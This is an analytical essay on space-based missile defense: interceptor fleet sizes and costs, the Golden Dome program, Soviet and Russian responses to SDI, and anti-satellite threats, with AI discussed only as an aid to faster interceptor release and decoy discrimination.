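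### Fast-burning missiles against fast decisions

The rival controls how long its missiles burn, and burn times already vary a good deal. Among liquid-fuel missiles, North Korea's Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and Russia's old SS-18 for 245 to 264. The solid-fuel Topol burns for 186 seconds, and North Korea's newer Hwasong-18, which also uses solid fuel, for about 170. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were 5 percent heavier. An American panel on missile defense reportedly heard in the 1980s that a missile could burn out in 60 seconds by giving up less than a fifth of its payload.

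AI could help by getting interceptors released sooner. The American Physical Society panel assumed that clouds would hide a solid-fuel missile for its first 30 seconds or so. Computing a path for the interceptor would take another 15 seconds, and a human decision perhaps 30 more. AI could greatly shorten the last two delays, but it could do less about the first, which depends mainly on what sensors can detect through cloud.

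Putting different burn and release times into the formula for Hami, at 4 km per second, shows how far this contest favors the missile:

| Burn time | Instant release | 15 s | 30 s | 45 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 s | 19,600 | 23,000 | 27,300 | 33,000 |
| 100 s | 67,000 | 91,000 | 130,000 | 201,000 |
| 60 s | 172,000 | 287,000 | 575,000 | 1.7 million |

Cutting the release time from 30 seconds to zero shrinks the fleet needed against today's missiles by 28 percent. If China then replaced those missiles with ones that burned for 100 seconds, the fleet would have to more than triple, even if the defender's AI still released interceptors instantly. With a 30-second release time, accounting for the interceptor's acceleration raises the fleet needed against a 100-second burn from 130,000 to about 240,000.

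Interceptors may gain time by launching as soon as a threat appears and correcting their course as the missile's path becomes clearer. Priedhorsky and Wells (2026) simulated this approach in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* and found that it reduced the number of interceptors needed, though it would require rocket motors with highly adjustable thrust. They left open how to detect the missile launch early enough.

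Lair and colleagues point out that a release time of 15 seconds leaves effectively no time for anyone to decide whether to fire. The system might fire at a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. China could exploit this by launching cheap rockets that look like a DF-31 in infrared, to make the defender use up its interceptors.

Replacing hundreds of missiles takes a rival years, and some states are still buying slow-burning ones. Russia's new Sarmat, which is due to replace the SS-18, uses liquid fuel. If it burns for 245 seconds, about 2,600 interceptors could take one shot at each of the 34 missiles in its larger field, at an initial cost of $11.4 billion and $2.3 billion a year after that. But this estimate gives interceptors an extra 100 seconds after burnout, while the missile releases its warheads. It may carry ten, and a hit near the end of that period might stop only the last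 one. Hitting every Sarmat before its engines stopped would take about 5,500 interceptors by the same formula.

A rival has other ways to complicate boost-phase defense:

- It can launch decoy rockets alongside the real ones, or make the upper stages swerve.
- It can fire silo missiles first and then launch mobile missiles through the gap left by the interceptors that went after them. A fleet with several sets of orbits could reduce this gap.
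- It can give each warhead its own small engine, so that they separate when the main engines stop and a later hit destroys only one. Russia tested such an arrangement in 2017, and some analysts think China's DF-61 has it.

Even a successful hit may destroy the booster but leave a live warhead, which would keep going and fall short of its target. If North Korea fired a missile at the United States, the warhead might land in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States. The American Physical Society panel thought it might not be possible to time an intercept to prevent this.

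### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of the fleet differ by a factor of 40 in the number of interceptors per missile, and by a factor of more than 100 in the price of each interceptor. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed 7,800 satellites to counter ten missiles. Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), estimated that countering 250 missiles would take 249,500, or 998 per missile, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025) cites a slightly lower estimate from Harrison, 950 per missile.

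| Estimate | Missiles launched together | Interceptors | Per missile | Price of each, in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lair and colleagues | 110, solid fuel | 27,319 | 248 | $4.3 million |
| American Physical Society | 10, liquid fuel | 5,500 | 550 | $19–32 million |
| American Physical Society | 10, solid fuel | 36,000 | 3,600 | $19–32 million |
| CBO | 10, two shots each | 7,800 | 780 | $22 million |
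| Harrison | 250 | 249,500 | 998 | over $24 million, with 20 years of replacements |
| Pimpale | 10, from one place | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.2 million |

Most of the disagreement about numbers comes from how long the interceptor has to fly. In the American Physical Society's solid-fuel case, the interceptor leaves after 75 seconds and the missile is out of reach after 165, which leaves 90 seconds of flight. Lair and colleagues give it 160 seconds. The required fleet size is inversely proportional to the square of the flight time, so this difference alone accounts for a factor of about three. The American Physical Society panel also allowed for the interceptor's acceleration and required at least one interceptor to be in range of every missile at every moment, whereas the simpler formula assumes the satellites are evenly spread and gives the average number in range.

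The CBO's fleet has two shots at each missile and uses near-polar orbits, which spread the satellites over almost the whole globe. The fleet is still fairly small, and Lair and colleagues infer that the CBO assumed a release time of about 15 seconds. Harrison told an interviewer that the missile's fuel type, solid or liquid, and the interceptor's own change in speed each make "a huge difference", according to Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space's *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock*.

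Of these estimates, Pimpale's has the most interceptors per missile and by far the lowest price per interceptor. By Pimpale's ratio, a fleet of 100,000 would be enough for only ten missiles launched from one place. It would be enough for about 28 by the American Physical Society's solid-fuel figure, 100 by Harrison's and 400 by Lair and colleagues'. Pimpale prices the fleet at $20 billion, but it would cost $2.2 trillion at the CBO's price per satellite.

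The studies also disagree about how much of the total cost is launch. Lair and colleagues assumed a very low price for the interceptor, $1.3 million, and the current commercial price for a Falcon 9 launch, about $4,200 per kilogram, so launch makes up around 70 percent of their total. The CBO assumed an expensive satellite and a launch price of $500 per kilogram, so launch makes up less than 5 percent of its total. Existing hardware suggests that $1.3 million is too low. The kill vehicle on America's ground-based interceptors cost about $60 million in today's money, and a complete SM-3 Block IIA, the Navy's most advanced interceptor of this kind, costs nearly $30 million. However, the military buys both in small numbers, and producing tens of thousands would lower the price.

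The best case for interceptors combines two favorable figures, an absentee ratio of 248 and Pimpale's $200,000 per interceptor. Covering one more missile from Hami would then cost $50 million, or $200 million over 20 years if each satellite lasts five. The American Physical Society panel estimates that an extra missile costs about $20 million, based on the Minuteman III. But if a first strike destroys 95 percent of the missiles, the rival must build 20 for each one that survives, which costs $400 million, so the attacker would spend less on interceptors than the rival spends on missiles.

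A 100-second burn reverses this, because the same coverage then costs about $940 million over 20 years. A higher price per interceptor also reverses it. If AI cut Lair and colleagues' figure of $4.3 million per interceptor tenfold, the two sides would spend roughly the same against today's missiles. A tenfold cut from the CBO's $22 million would still leave the attacker spending more than five times as much as the rival. Whether AI makes boost-phase defense affordable therefore depends heavily on what an interceptor would cost without AI, which nobody outside the program knows yet.

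### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States has started to develop these weapons. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defense, now called Golden Dome, that would include a large fleet of boost-phase interceptors in orbit. Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be finished within three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has since raised the estimate to $185 billion.

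In May 2026 the CBO estimated that a system matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The orbital interceptors account for $743 billion of that, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Keeping 7,800 of them in orbit for 20 years would require building roughly 30,000. The CBO designed this layer to defend against a single wave of ten missiles from a regional power such as North Korea. It concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they have now.

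Harrison estimated in War on the Rocks that a more ambitious system, built to defeat salvos of hundreds of missiles, would cost $3.6 trillion over 20 years and still let some missiles through. He capped spending in any one year at a quarter of the defense budget.

Guetlein disputed the CBO's figure the week it came out (SpaceNews, *Golden Dome chief pushes back on $1.2 trillion CBO estimate*). Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors. "They don't know what Golden Dome will cost," Karako said, adding that the CBO admits this.

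Karako's objection is fair as far as the budget goes. The CBO had no specific plans to work from, so it costed a notional design, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. It suggests that the Pentagon may be planning a more limited system than the order describes, or paying for parts of it from other accounts. But a smaller fleet would stop fewer missiles, and secrecy about the design doesn't affect the absentee ratio. If the Pentagon can build the orbital layer for a fraction of the CBO's figure, it is most likely planning a much cheaper satellite or a much more limited defense.

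The administration asked for about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 budget. Only $398 million of this was in the regular request, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The rest depended on a separate bill under a procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster.

The Space Force has awarded 12 companies agreements worth up to $3.2 billion for work on orbital interceptors, and several have announced prototypes. By 2028, the Space Force wants to demonstrate an interceptor capability in orbit that works with the rest of Golden Dome, a modest goal compared with having thousands of interceptors on station. Guetlein has particularly emphasized command and control, where AI could most directly shorten the release time.

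The boost-phase interceptors may not reach production. In April 2026 Guetlein told lawmakers that "we will not go into production" if they proved unaffordable (Defense One, 2026). Without any interceptors in orbit, the CBO's total cost estimate falls from $1.2 trillion to $448 billion. In August experts were still complaining that secrecy made it difficult to estimate costs independently, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*.

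### Warheads among decoys

An interceptor that waits for the midcourse phase has 20 to 30 minutes to reach its target instead of two or three, so it can come from much farther away and the defender needs fewer interceptors. Harrison's orbital fleet for 250 missiles shrinks from 249,500 interceptors to 100,000, and its 20-year cost falls from more than $6 trillion to nearly $1.5 trillion. Mike Griffin, a former Pentagon technology chief, considers midcourse interception the easier option from orbit, according to the title of Sherman (2025, *Griffin*).

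The difficulty is telling the warhead from decoys. In the vacuum of space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the rival can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites the American Physical Society's judgment that, within 15 years, the current American midcourse system can't be expected to reliably handle anything beyond the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defense over more than 65 years, most of it on intercepting intercontinental missiles.

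AI might help more here than in the boost phase, because sensors have several minutes to observe the objects. A decoy may cool faster than a warhead or wobble differently, and a program that combined radar and infrared data over that time could detect differences too small for a human analyst or a simple rule to detect.

If 20 surviving missiles each release one warhead and ten balloons, a defender who can't tell them apart has 220 objects to shoot at. A program that correctly dismisses 90 percent of the balloons cuts this to about 40. But if it also mistakes 5 percent of the warheads for balloons, the defender has a 64 percent chance of ignoring at least one warhead. Labeling more objects as possible warheads would reduce that risk but require more interceptors. The rival's engineers would also try to remove the differences the program relies on, as they would with decoys on land.

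Boost-phase and midcourse defenses can also interfere with each other. A hit on the booster may leave an intact warhead tumbling in a cloud of debris, which makes the warhead harder for the next interceptor to identify. If the warhead explodes when struck, the flash may blind sensors tracking other missiles.

### How much easier is a ragged retaliation?

The large fleets above are sized to stop a full salvo. A first strike would leave fewer missiles, probably fired at scattered times, which would help the defender in two ways.

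The number of interceptors needed is proportional to the number of missiles launched together. If a strike destroyed 104 of Hami's 110 missiles and the other six were launched together, the formula gives about 1,500 interceptors instead of 27,300. If those missiles burned for 100 seconds, stopping the six would take about 7,100 interceptors instead of the 130,000 needed for all 110.

A defender also needs fewer interceptors when launches are spread out in time or distance. A satellite moves some 1,500 km in about 200 seconds, which is roughly the width of the area from which an interceptor can reach the missile field. The American Physical Society panel concluded that fresh interceptors would replace the old ones on about that timescale, so a defender could treat launches at least 200 seconds apart as a series of single missiles. Stopping the six missiles from Hami would then take no more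 interceptors than stopping one, apart from replacements for those already fired. Missiles launched at the same moment from places more than about 1,300 km apart also count as single launches.

The formula gives a fleet of about 250 interceptors for one missile, 1/110 of what the full salvo requires. That is too optimistic because the formula ensures only an average of one interceptor in reach. If the satellites were scattered at random, none would be in reach 37 percent of the time, though careful spacing of the orbits would reduce that share. The panel's figures are safer here because they guarantee coverage. They are 1,600 interceptors for a single solid-fuel missile if the system fires automatically, and 3,600 if someone has 30 seconds to decide.

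A surviving submarine that fired one missile a minute could launch four within 200 seconds. At the panel's ratios, stopping all four would take 6,400 orbiting interceptors if they fired automatically, or 14,400 if the system allowed time for a decision to fire. Stopping missiles from Russian submarines near the Arctic would take more, because the interceptors would have to cover higher latitudes.

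A smaller retaliation also makes midcourse defense easier. The CBO's design has three ground sites with 60 long-range interceptors each. Those 180 interceptors could cover fewer than half of 400 single-warhead missiles, but against 20 the defender would have nine shots at each. It could fire a few, see whether they hit, and fire again. If each missile released ten decoy balloons, there would be more objects than interceptors, and the defender would lose most of this advantage.

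The rival can also launch its surviving missiles closer together without repairing its communications. A standing order could require any crew that had lost contact to fire exactly on the next hour, so the crews would need only accurate clocks to launch a salvo. Waiting would give the attacker up to an hour more to find the launchers. But the order would cost almost nothing, and it could force the attacker to build enough interceptors to stop all the surviving missiles at once.

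Saving money by buying fewer interceptors also makes the defense depend on the strike leaving few missiles that can launch together. A fleet of 3,600 interceptors might be adequate against surviving missiles launched one at a time. But if China launched on warning and all 110 missiles left Hami together, the simple formula suggests that about 14 or 15 interceptors would be within reach. Even if every one hit, about 95 missiles would continue into midcourse.

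## How did Moscow respond to American missile defense, and did it work?

After Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, Moscow had to plan against American interceptors in orbit. The Soviet Union was well behind the United States in computing and electronics, so its response is the best historical evidence on whether a technologically weaker state can keep its deterrent.

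Much of this evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defense industry. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig used the papers to reconstruct which programs Soviet leaders approved and which they dropped.

### What Moscow was afraid of

Soviet leaders accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after a first strike. The United States was building more accurate missiles and was about to put some in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Moscow saw these missiles and SDI as one coordinated effort, in which SDI would only have to weaken whatever retaliation the Soviet Union could still manage, not stop a full attack. American intelligence analysts thought Soviet leaders judged their own missile defenses similarly, as unreliable against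 a full attack but valuable against a weakened one. Pimpale's argument for combining a strike with interceptors rests on the same logic.

Soviet weapons programs were slower to change. The commission that oversaw military industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with Reagan's plan. Washington didn't formally set up SDI until 1984.

### The case for copying it

Soviet weapons designers saw SDI as a chance to win money for their own projects, but a commission advising the government, led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, concluded that prototypes of lasers and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had already spent years on a laser meant to destroy warheads and had abandoned it in 1978 because it didn't perform well enough.

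The designers got their way at first. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programs, D-20 for ground-based defenses and SK-1000 for space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a layered missile defense, but nobody committed to building one.

Much of this work was already under way. SK-1000 included the Mir space station, the Buran shuttle and nearly every other launcher and satellite then in development, probably because the designers thought the label would protect their funding. Soviet work on orbital weapons also predated Reagan's speech. *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (Stein, 2025) dates the decree for Fon, a program to develop orbiting lasers and missiles, to about five years before the speech.

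### The 1987 launch of Skif

The Soviet Union began developing Skif, an orbiting laser for attacking satellites, in 1976. By 1984 its designers still had no laser suitable for space. They planned to fly a demonstration craft with a laser of about one megawatt, borrowed from an aircraft project. In 1985 the leadership told them to launch a mock-up sooner. The mock-up became Skif-DM, an 80-tonne spacecraft also known as Polyus.

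The mock-up carried a radar, a low-power laser for aiming, and targets to release and track. In October 1986 Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, where they argued over testing missile defenses in space. Soviet officials then became more careful about their tests, and in February 1987 they canceled the target experiments. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment.

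On 15 May 1987 the new Energiya rocket worked, but a software error in the Polyus spacecraft's guidance system kept the craft from reaching orbit. By September all work on the next craft had stopped. Polyus had no laser powerful enough to be a weapon, though some popular accounts describe it as a laser battle station. Podvig thinks a successful flight would probably have complicated Moscow's efforts to limit weapons in space.

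### The case for defeating it cheaply

In 1986 Velikhov and two colleagues, Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, published a study of how to defeat a layered defense without copying it, an approach that became known as the asymmetric response. Lair and colleagues describe its two parts. *Active* measures would attack the defense with fast-burning missiles fired at satellites from the ground, ground-based lasers and explosive mines in orbit. *Passive* measures would help more warheads get past the defense. The Soviet Union could build more missiles, put more warheads on the ones it had, or add cheap unarmed missiles with crude guidance.

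Two days after the Reykjavik meeting ended without a deal, the Politburo asked for countermeasures against a layered American defense. In 1987 the leadership approved two programs. One, Kontseptsiya-R, brought together several anti-satellite projects. The other, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), dealt with missiles. Its designers considered several ideas:

- New engines would shorten the boost phase.
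- Missiles would spin in flight, which would spread a laser's heat around the whole body instead of concentrating it on one spot.
- The heavy SS-18 would carry eight small second stages that separated early in the flight. An interceptor fleet that arrived after they separated would have eight targets to hit instead of one.
- Warheads would glide or maneuver, which would make their paths harder to predict.
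- Silos would stand 0.5 to 1 km apart, instead of the usual 6 to 10 km, so that the explosion over one could destroy warheads on their way to the next.

The plans also included hardening the SS-18's silos to withstand 4,500 pounds per square inch, 50 percent more than the silo in Lieber and Press's model. This would help little against warheads as accurate as today's. If the distance at which a warhead destroys a silo shrinks with the cube root of the silo's hardness, one Minuteman III warhead would have about a 69 percent chance of destroying the hardened silo under their formula, down from 74 percent.

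Moscow didn't carry out any of the Protivodeystviye measures at the time. They were mainly meant for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defenses. They would also have had to wait for the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s. By 1990 only three of the anti-SDI projects had reached flight tests: a gliding warhead and two anti-satellite weapons, one of which was in service from 1991 to 1993.

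Soviet plans for countermeasures affected Moscow's policy before anyone built the weapons. At Reykjavik, Moscow withdrew an offer of deep cuts in its missiles because Reagan wouldn't limit SDI. By the end of 1987, it had effectively dropped that demand and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders felt able to pursue arms reductions partly because they now had detailed plans for cheap countermeasures that their industry could build.

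### What each side would have paid

Soviet planners estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. These figures compare the anti-satellite program with the Soviet version of SDI, not with SDI itself. The SK-1000 total probably also included the space station and the shuttle. Podvig warns that all cost estimates for Soviet military programs are very unreliable.

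The American program had changed by then. Early designs put several interceptors on one large satellite, which would have been an easy target. Brilliant Pebbles, which began in the late 1980s, gave each interceptor its own small satellite and sensors. In 1991 congressional auditors put the cost of the 4,600 interceptors planned for the first phase at $6.4 billion, or about $1.4 million each. That is about $3.4 million in today's money, including management and other fees. Without the fees, the figure is about $1.3 million, within the range Pimpale uses.

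A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that the cost ratio favored small ground-launched anti-satellite missiles over undefended Brilliant Pebbles interceptors by about 40 to 1. This is better evidence than the Soviet figures because it compares a countermeasure with the American system and comes from the laboratory where that system originated. Lair and colleagues caution that the anti-satellite missiles Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study. If they cost ten times as much, the ratio would still be 4 to 1.

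Brilliant Pebbles also had technical problems unrelated to Soviet countermeasures. Most studies assumed the interceptors would reach 6 km per second, but 1987 technology would have given them only about 1 km per second. At a sixth of the speed, an interceptor can cover only about a thirty-sixth of the area. A 1992 test of a 2 km per second version failed, and the United States canceled the program in 1993.

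### From the Topol-M to Putin's speech

In 1989 Soviet designers began work on a new solid-fuel missile with a single warhead, which became the Topol-M. Russia put the first two in silos in 1997 and added a truck-mounted version in 2006. The Topol-M reportedly burns out much sooner than the older Topol, which makes it suited to defeating Brilliant Pebbles. The United States had canceled that program in 1993, four years before Russia fielded the missile.

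In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty to defend itself against a few missiles from states such as North Korea. It later installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Even if every interceptor hit, they would stop less than 3 percent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads. But if a first strike left only 18 of those warheads, the United States could fire two interceptors at each. Soviet leaders saw this danger in 1983, and it helps explain why such a small defense worried Moscow.

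In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including Avangard, Sarmat, Burevestnik and Poseidon, and said they could overcome even the most advanced missile defenses. In May 2026 he again linked Russia's work on its nuclear forces to the American withdrawal from the treaty, according to the state news agency TASS. That explanation is incomplete, because Avangard began 15 years before the withdrawal and Sarmat replaces a missile that was wearing out anyway.

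### Avangard

A rocket carries Russia's Avangard glide vehicle most of the way to space, and the vehicle then glides and turns through the upper atmosphere. America's ground-based interceptors are poorly suited to stopping it because they work only above the atmosphere and have to predict where a warhead will be. An interceptor in orbit could still hit the rocket, a slow-burning Soviet missile called the SS-19, during its boost phase.

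The glider dates from February 1987, when the Soviet government approved a missile called Albatros to carry it. The government canceled the missile in 1989, but designers flew the glider twice in 1990. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the program went quiet until February 2004, when Russia tested the glider again and presented it as an answer to American missile defense. At least one test in the 2010s reportedly failed. The first Avangards entered service in December 2019.

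Russia says Avangard can fly at 27 times the speed of sound (Associated Press, via Michigan Public, 2026). Ordinary intercontinental warheads travel at more than 20 times the speed of sound, so Avangard's ability to turn matters more than its speed. Liang (2026), in *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, counts 12 active SS-19 missiles. At one Avangard glider per missile, they carry less than 1 percent of Russia's deployed warheads.

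### Sarmat

Sarmat is a heavy liquid-fuel missile that can probably carry up to ten warheads, though Russia has said 15. Russia has advertised that the missile can attack the United States by flying south over the Antarctic, avoiding the radars and interceptors that face north. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Launches updates*, Sarmat also has a shorter boost phase, intended to make interception harder.

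Russia hasn't demonstrated the southern route. From the missile field at Uzhur in Siberia, Washington is about 9,500 km away over the Arctic and 30,500 km over the Antarctic. Putin claims the missile has a range of more than 35,000 km, but Western analysts estimate about 18,000 km. The successful test in May 2026 covered only about 6,000 km. The idea isn't new. RussianSpaceWeb notes that analysts had long credited the SS-18's family of missiles with the same ability, and the Soviet Union kept an orbital bombardment system until 1983.

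The Sarmat program has repeatedly fallen behind schedule. Russia planned to begin testing in 2015 and field the missile in 2018, but the first tests came in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), and the first full flight came in April 2022. A test in February 2023 failed. Another in September 2024 was probably a catastrophic failure, according to RUSI's *Russia's Sarmat Test Failure*, and a third failed in November 2025. The second successful flight came on 12 May 2026, a week after the head of the plant that makes the missile was reportedly arrested on corruption charges, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026).

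Sarmat may now be entering service. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) describes satellite images that the International Institute for Strategic Studies published in November. An image from June shows an empty missile transporter and a crane beside a silo at Uzhur, which suggests that crews had loaded a missile. Images from October show activity at a second base, where Russia may have been preparing for another test or may have already held one.

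The Soviet Union deployed Sarmat's predecessor after 20 successful tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM*. If Russia is deploying Sarmat after two successes, it has accepted much less testing. But even an unreliable Sarmat would be dangerous. Analysts expect Russia to deploy 46, and if only two in five worked, as in the tests so far, about 18 would fly, carrying some 180 warheads.

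American missile defense is only one reason for building it. Sam Lair argues in The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, that rivalry inside Russia's missile industry and the influence of its liquid-fuel design bureaus also drive such projects.

### Burevestnik and Poseidon

Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor meant to give it almost unlimited range. It can fly low, take a roundabout route and approach from a direction that radars don't cover. Ground-based and orbital interceptors designed to hit ballistic missiles in space can't reach it, but fighters and ordinary air defenses could shoot it down if they found it.

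The Burevestnik's test record is poor. In 2019 an explosion on the White Sea killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists, and American officials linked it to the recovery of a crashed Burevestnik. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, but many Western experts were skeptical of the missile, according to C4ISRNet's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023). In October 2025 Russia's top general said one had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours, or roughly 930 km/h. By late August 2026 both aircraft that Russia uses to track missile tests were on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, a possible sign of another test, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

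Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia designed to carry a nuclear weapon to an enemy's coast. Missile defenses can't stop it because it stays underwater. But a fast underwater vehicle is noisy, and even at 100 km/h Poseidon would take about four days to travel 10,000 km. An attacker could also sink the submarine carrying it. Russian television revealed the drone in a diagram in 2015, and Putin announced its first test under nuclear power in October 2025.

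In May 2026 Putin said both weapons were in the final stages of development. Even if launched on warning, both are too slow to hit an attacker's missiles before they launch, but Russia could still use them to retaliate. They may also be taking attention from the rest of Russia's arsenal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95 to 92 percent in 2025, while Putin concentrated on these two and a new medium-range missile.

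### How long the answers took

| | Work began | First full flight or powered test | In service | Years of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topol-M | 1989 | 1994 | 1997 | 8 |
| Avangard | 1987 | 1990 (glider) | 2019 | 32 |
| Sarmat | About 2010 | 2022 | Possibly 2026 | About 16 |
| Burevestnik | Probably early 2000s | 2017, by Putin's account | Not yet | More than 20 so far |
| Poseidon | 2015 or earlier | 2025 | Not yet | At least 11 so far |

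The Topol-M entered service 14 years after Reagan's speech, and Avangard 17 years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Soviet collapse explains part of the delay, but even the Topol-M, a conventional design, took eight years to develop, and the most exotic weapons took longest or remain unfinished. A rival in a hurry would do better to add decoys or warheads to its existing missiles.

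Moscow could take its time because it began responding before the United States had a working orbital defense. It approved D-20 and SK-1000 when SDI was still a research program, and its 1987 countermeasures came before the United States had settled on Brilliant Pebbles. A rival that reacts to plans gains time, but it may prepare for a system that nobody builds. A weapon can also outlast the threat that justified it, as Avangard did.

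### Answers to a defense that nobody built

Russia has kept its deterrent since 1983, but the United States has never had enough interceptors to threaten it, so Russian missiles would have got through even if Moscow had not responded. The Topol-M has never had to outrun an interceptor in orbit, and Avangard has never had to evade one in war. The history therefore shows that a weaker state can find plausible countermeasures and keep working on them for decades, but not how well they would perform.

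Countermeasures can work without being used in a war if they persuade the other side not to build a defense. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, said that a defense would be worth deploying only if it could survive attack and if adding to it cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome it. Cheap Soviet countermeasures made both conditions harder to meet. But it is hard to tell how much they contributed to Washington's decision to cancel Brilliant Pebbles, because the Cold War had ended by then and the technology was far behind the plan.

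Some Americans think SDI succeeded without being built. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, holds in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the program played some role in ending the Cold War. Stein also notes that Moscow couldn't match American spending. On this view, an arms race can defeat a rival by exhausting it, even if the rival keeps its missiles.

Podvig's documents are strong evidence that SDI didn't force Moscow into a ruinous effort to copy it. The Soviet Union didn't change its main negotiating positions when it agreed in late 1984 to return to arms talks, and most of its supposed anti-SDI projects either already existed or existed only on paper. Podvig found no evidence that these projects added much to the burden of military spending. The documents are one official's papers, however, so they can't settle why the Cold War ended.

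Soviet planners also had thousands of nuclear warheads and knew in some detail what SDI was supposed to do, advantages that a future rival might lack. A rival facing a secret system that AI could redesign within months would have less time to find the system's weak points.

### China and the "Andropov solution"

Chinese officials have studied this history. According to Lair and colleagues, senior diplomats and military specialists reportedly said that China would respond asymmetrically, as the Soviet Union had. They called this the "Andropov solution", after Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader when Reagan announced SDI. Stein sees China's 2021 test of an orbital bombardment system as preparation for getting around future defenses in space. In May 2026, Putin and Xi Jinping raised concerns about American missile defense and interceptors in orbit in a joint statement.

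China has the money and industry to carry out far more of the Soviet plan than Moscow did. It has hundreds of new silos to fill, and it can put fast-burning missiles in them from the start instead of waiting for old missiles to wear out.

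## Could one power keep its own satellites working and deny rivals theirs?

Soviet plans to counter American interceptors included shooting them down. The United States, Russia, China and India have all tested weapons against satellites. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 pieces of debris from such tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

These weapons threaten a satellite system designed for a disarming strike more than they threaten most others, because all of it has to work at the hour the attacker chooses. To retaliate, a rival needs only a few minutes' gap in coverage over its missiles.

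### How small a gap is enough

Satellites in a large fleet fly in orbital planes, rings of satellites that follow one another along the same path. If a communications network loses a few planes, its users connect through neighboring ones, and at worst they wait some minutes for a slower link. Interceptors in neighboring planes can't fill a gap as easily, because each has only two or three minutes to reach its missile.

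Of the 27,300 interceptors in the fleet sized for China's silo field at Hami, about 110 are within reach of the field at any moment. If China destroyed those 110, or 0.4 percent of the fleet, all 110 missiles at Hami could get past the boost-phase defense. Other interceptors would move into range within about 200 seconds, so keeping the gap open for ten minutes might require destroying 330 in total. A communications network that lost that many satellites would still serve nearly all its users.

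In practice the gap would probably be uneven. Lair and colleagues expect losses to leave patches of thin coverage, because interceptors cross the area on many different paths. But if half of the interceptors within reach were gone, about half of a full salvo would still get through.

The attacker can choose when to strike, so it could wait for a gap in its satellite coverage to pass. If a fleet had 100 evenly spaced orbital planes and lost five neighboring ones, the gap would take a little over an hour to pass over a missile field as the Earth turned. But the attacker has to cover several missile fields and any submarines at the same time, so each further gap leaves it fewer hours in which to strike.

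### The 40 to 1 estimate

*ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles* (Speed, 1990) gives the Livermore estimate that anti-satellite missiles would have a 40-to-1 cost advantage over Brilliant Pebbles. A missile that only has to be 500 km up when a satellite passes needs about 3.5 km per second of delta-v (the total change in speed its engines must supply), while putting the satellite in that orbit takes about 9.7 km per second. For the same payload, the missile can therefore weigh about a seventh as much as the rocket that launches the satellite.

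The larger advantage comes from geometry. The rival has to destroy only the interceptors within reach of its missiles, but the other side has to pay for the whole fleet. If an interceptor costs *S* in orbit, a share *f* of the fleet is within reach, and an anti-satellite weapon costs *A*, then

$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{S}{fA}$$

Speed assumed that each interceptor costs $2 million, that 10 percent of them are within reach of the missile, and that each weapon used against them costs $500,000, double the original estimate. The calculation also assumes that every weapon hits and that the interceptors have no defenses. If only half of the weapons hit, the cost ratio falls to 20 to 1. The 10 percent includes interceptors that arrive after the missile's engines stop, while it is releasing its warheads. Only 1 or 2 percent could arrive before the engines stop.

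| | Interceptor in orbit | Share within reach | Weapon | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case, 1990 prices | $2 million | 10% | $0.5 million | 40 to 1 |
| Free launch | $1.1–1.4 million | 10% | $0.5 million | 22–28 to 1 |
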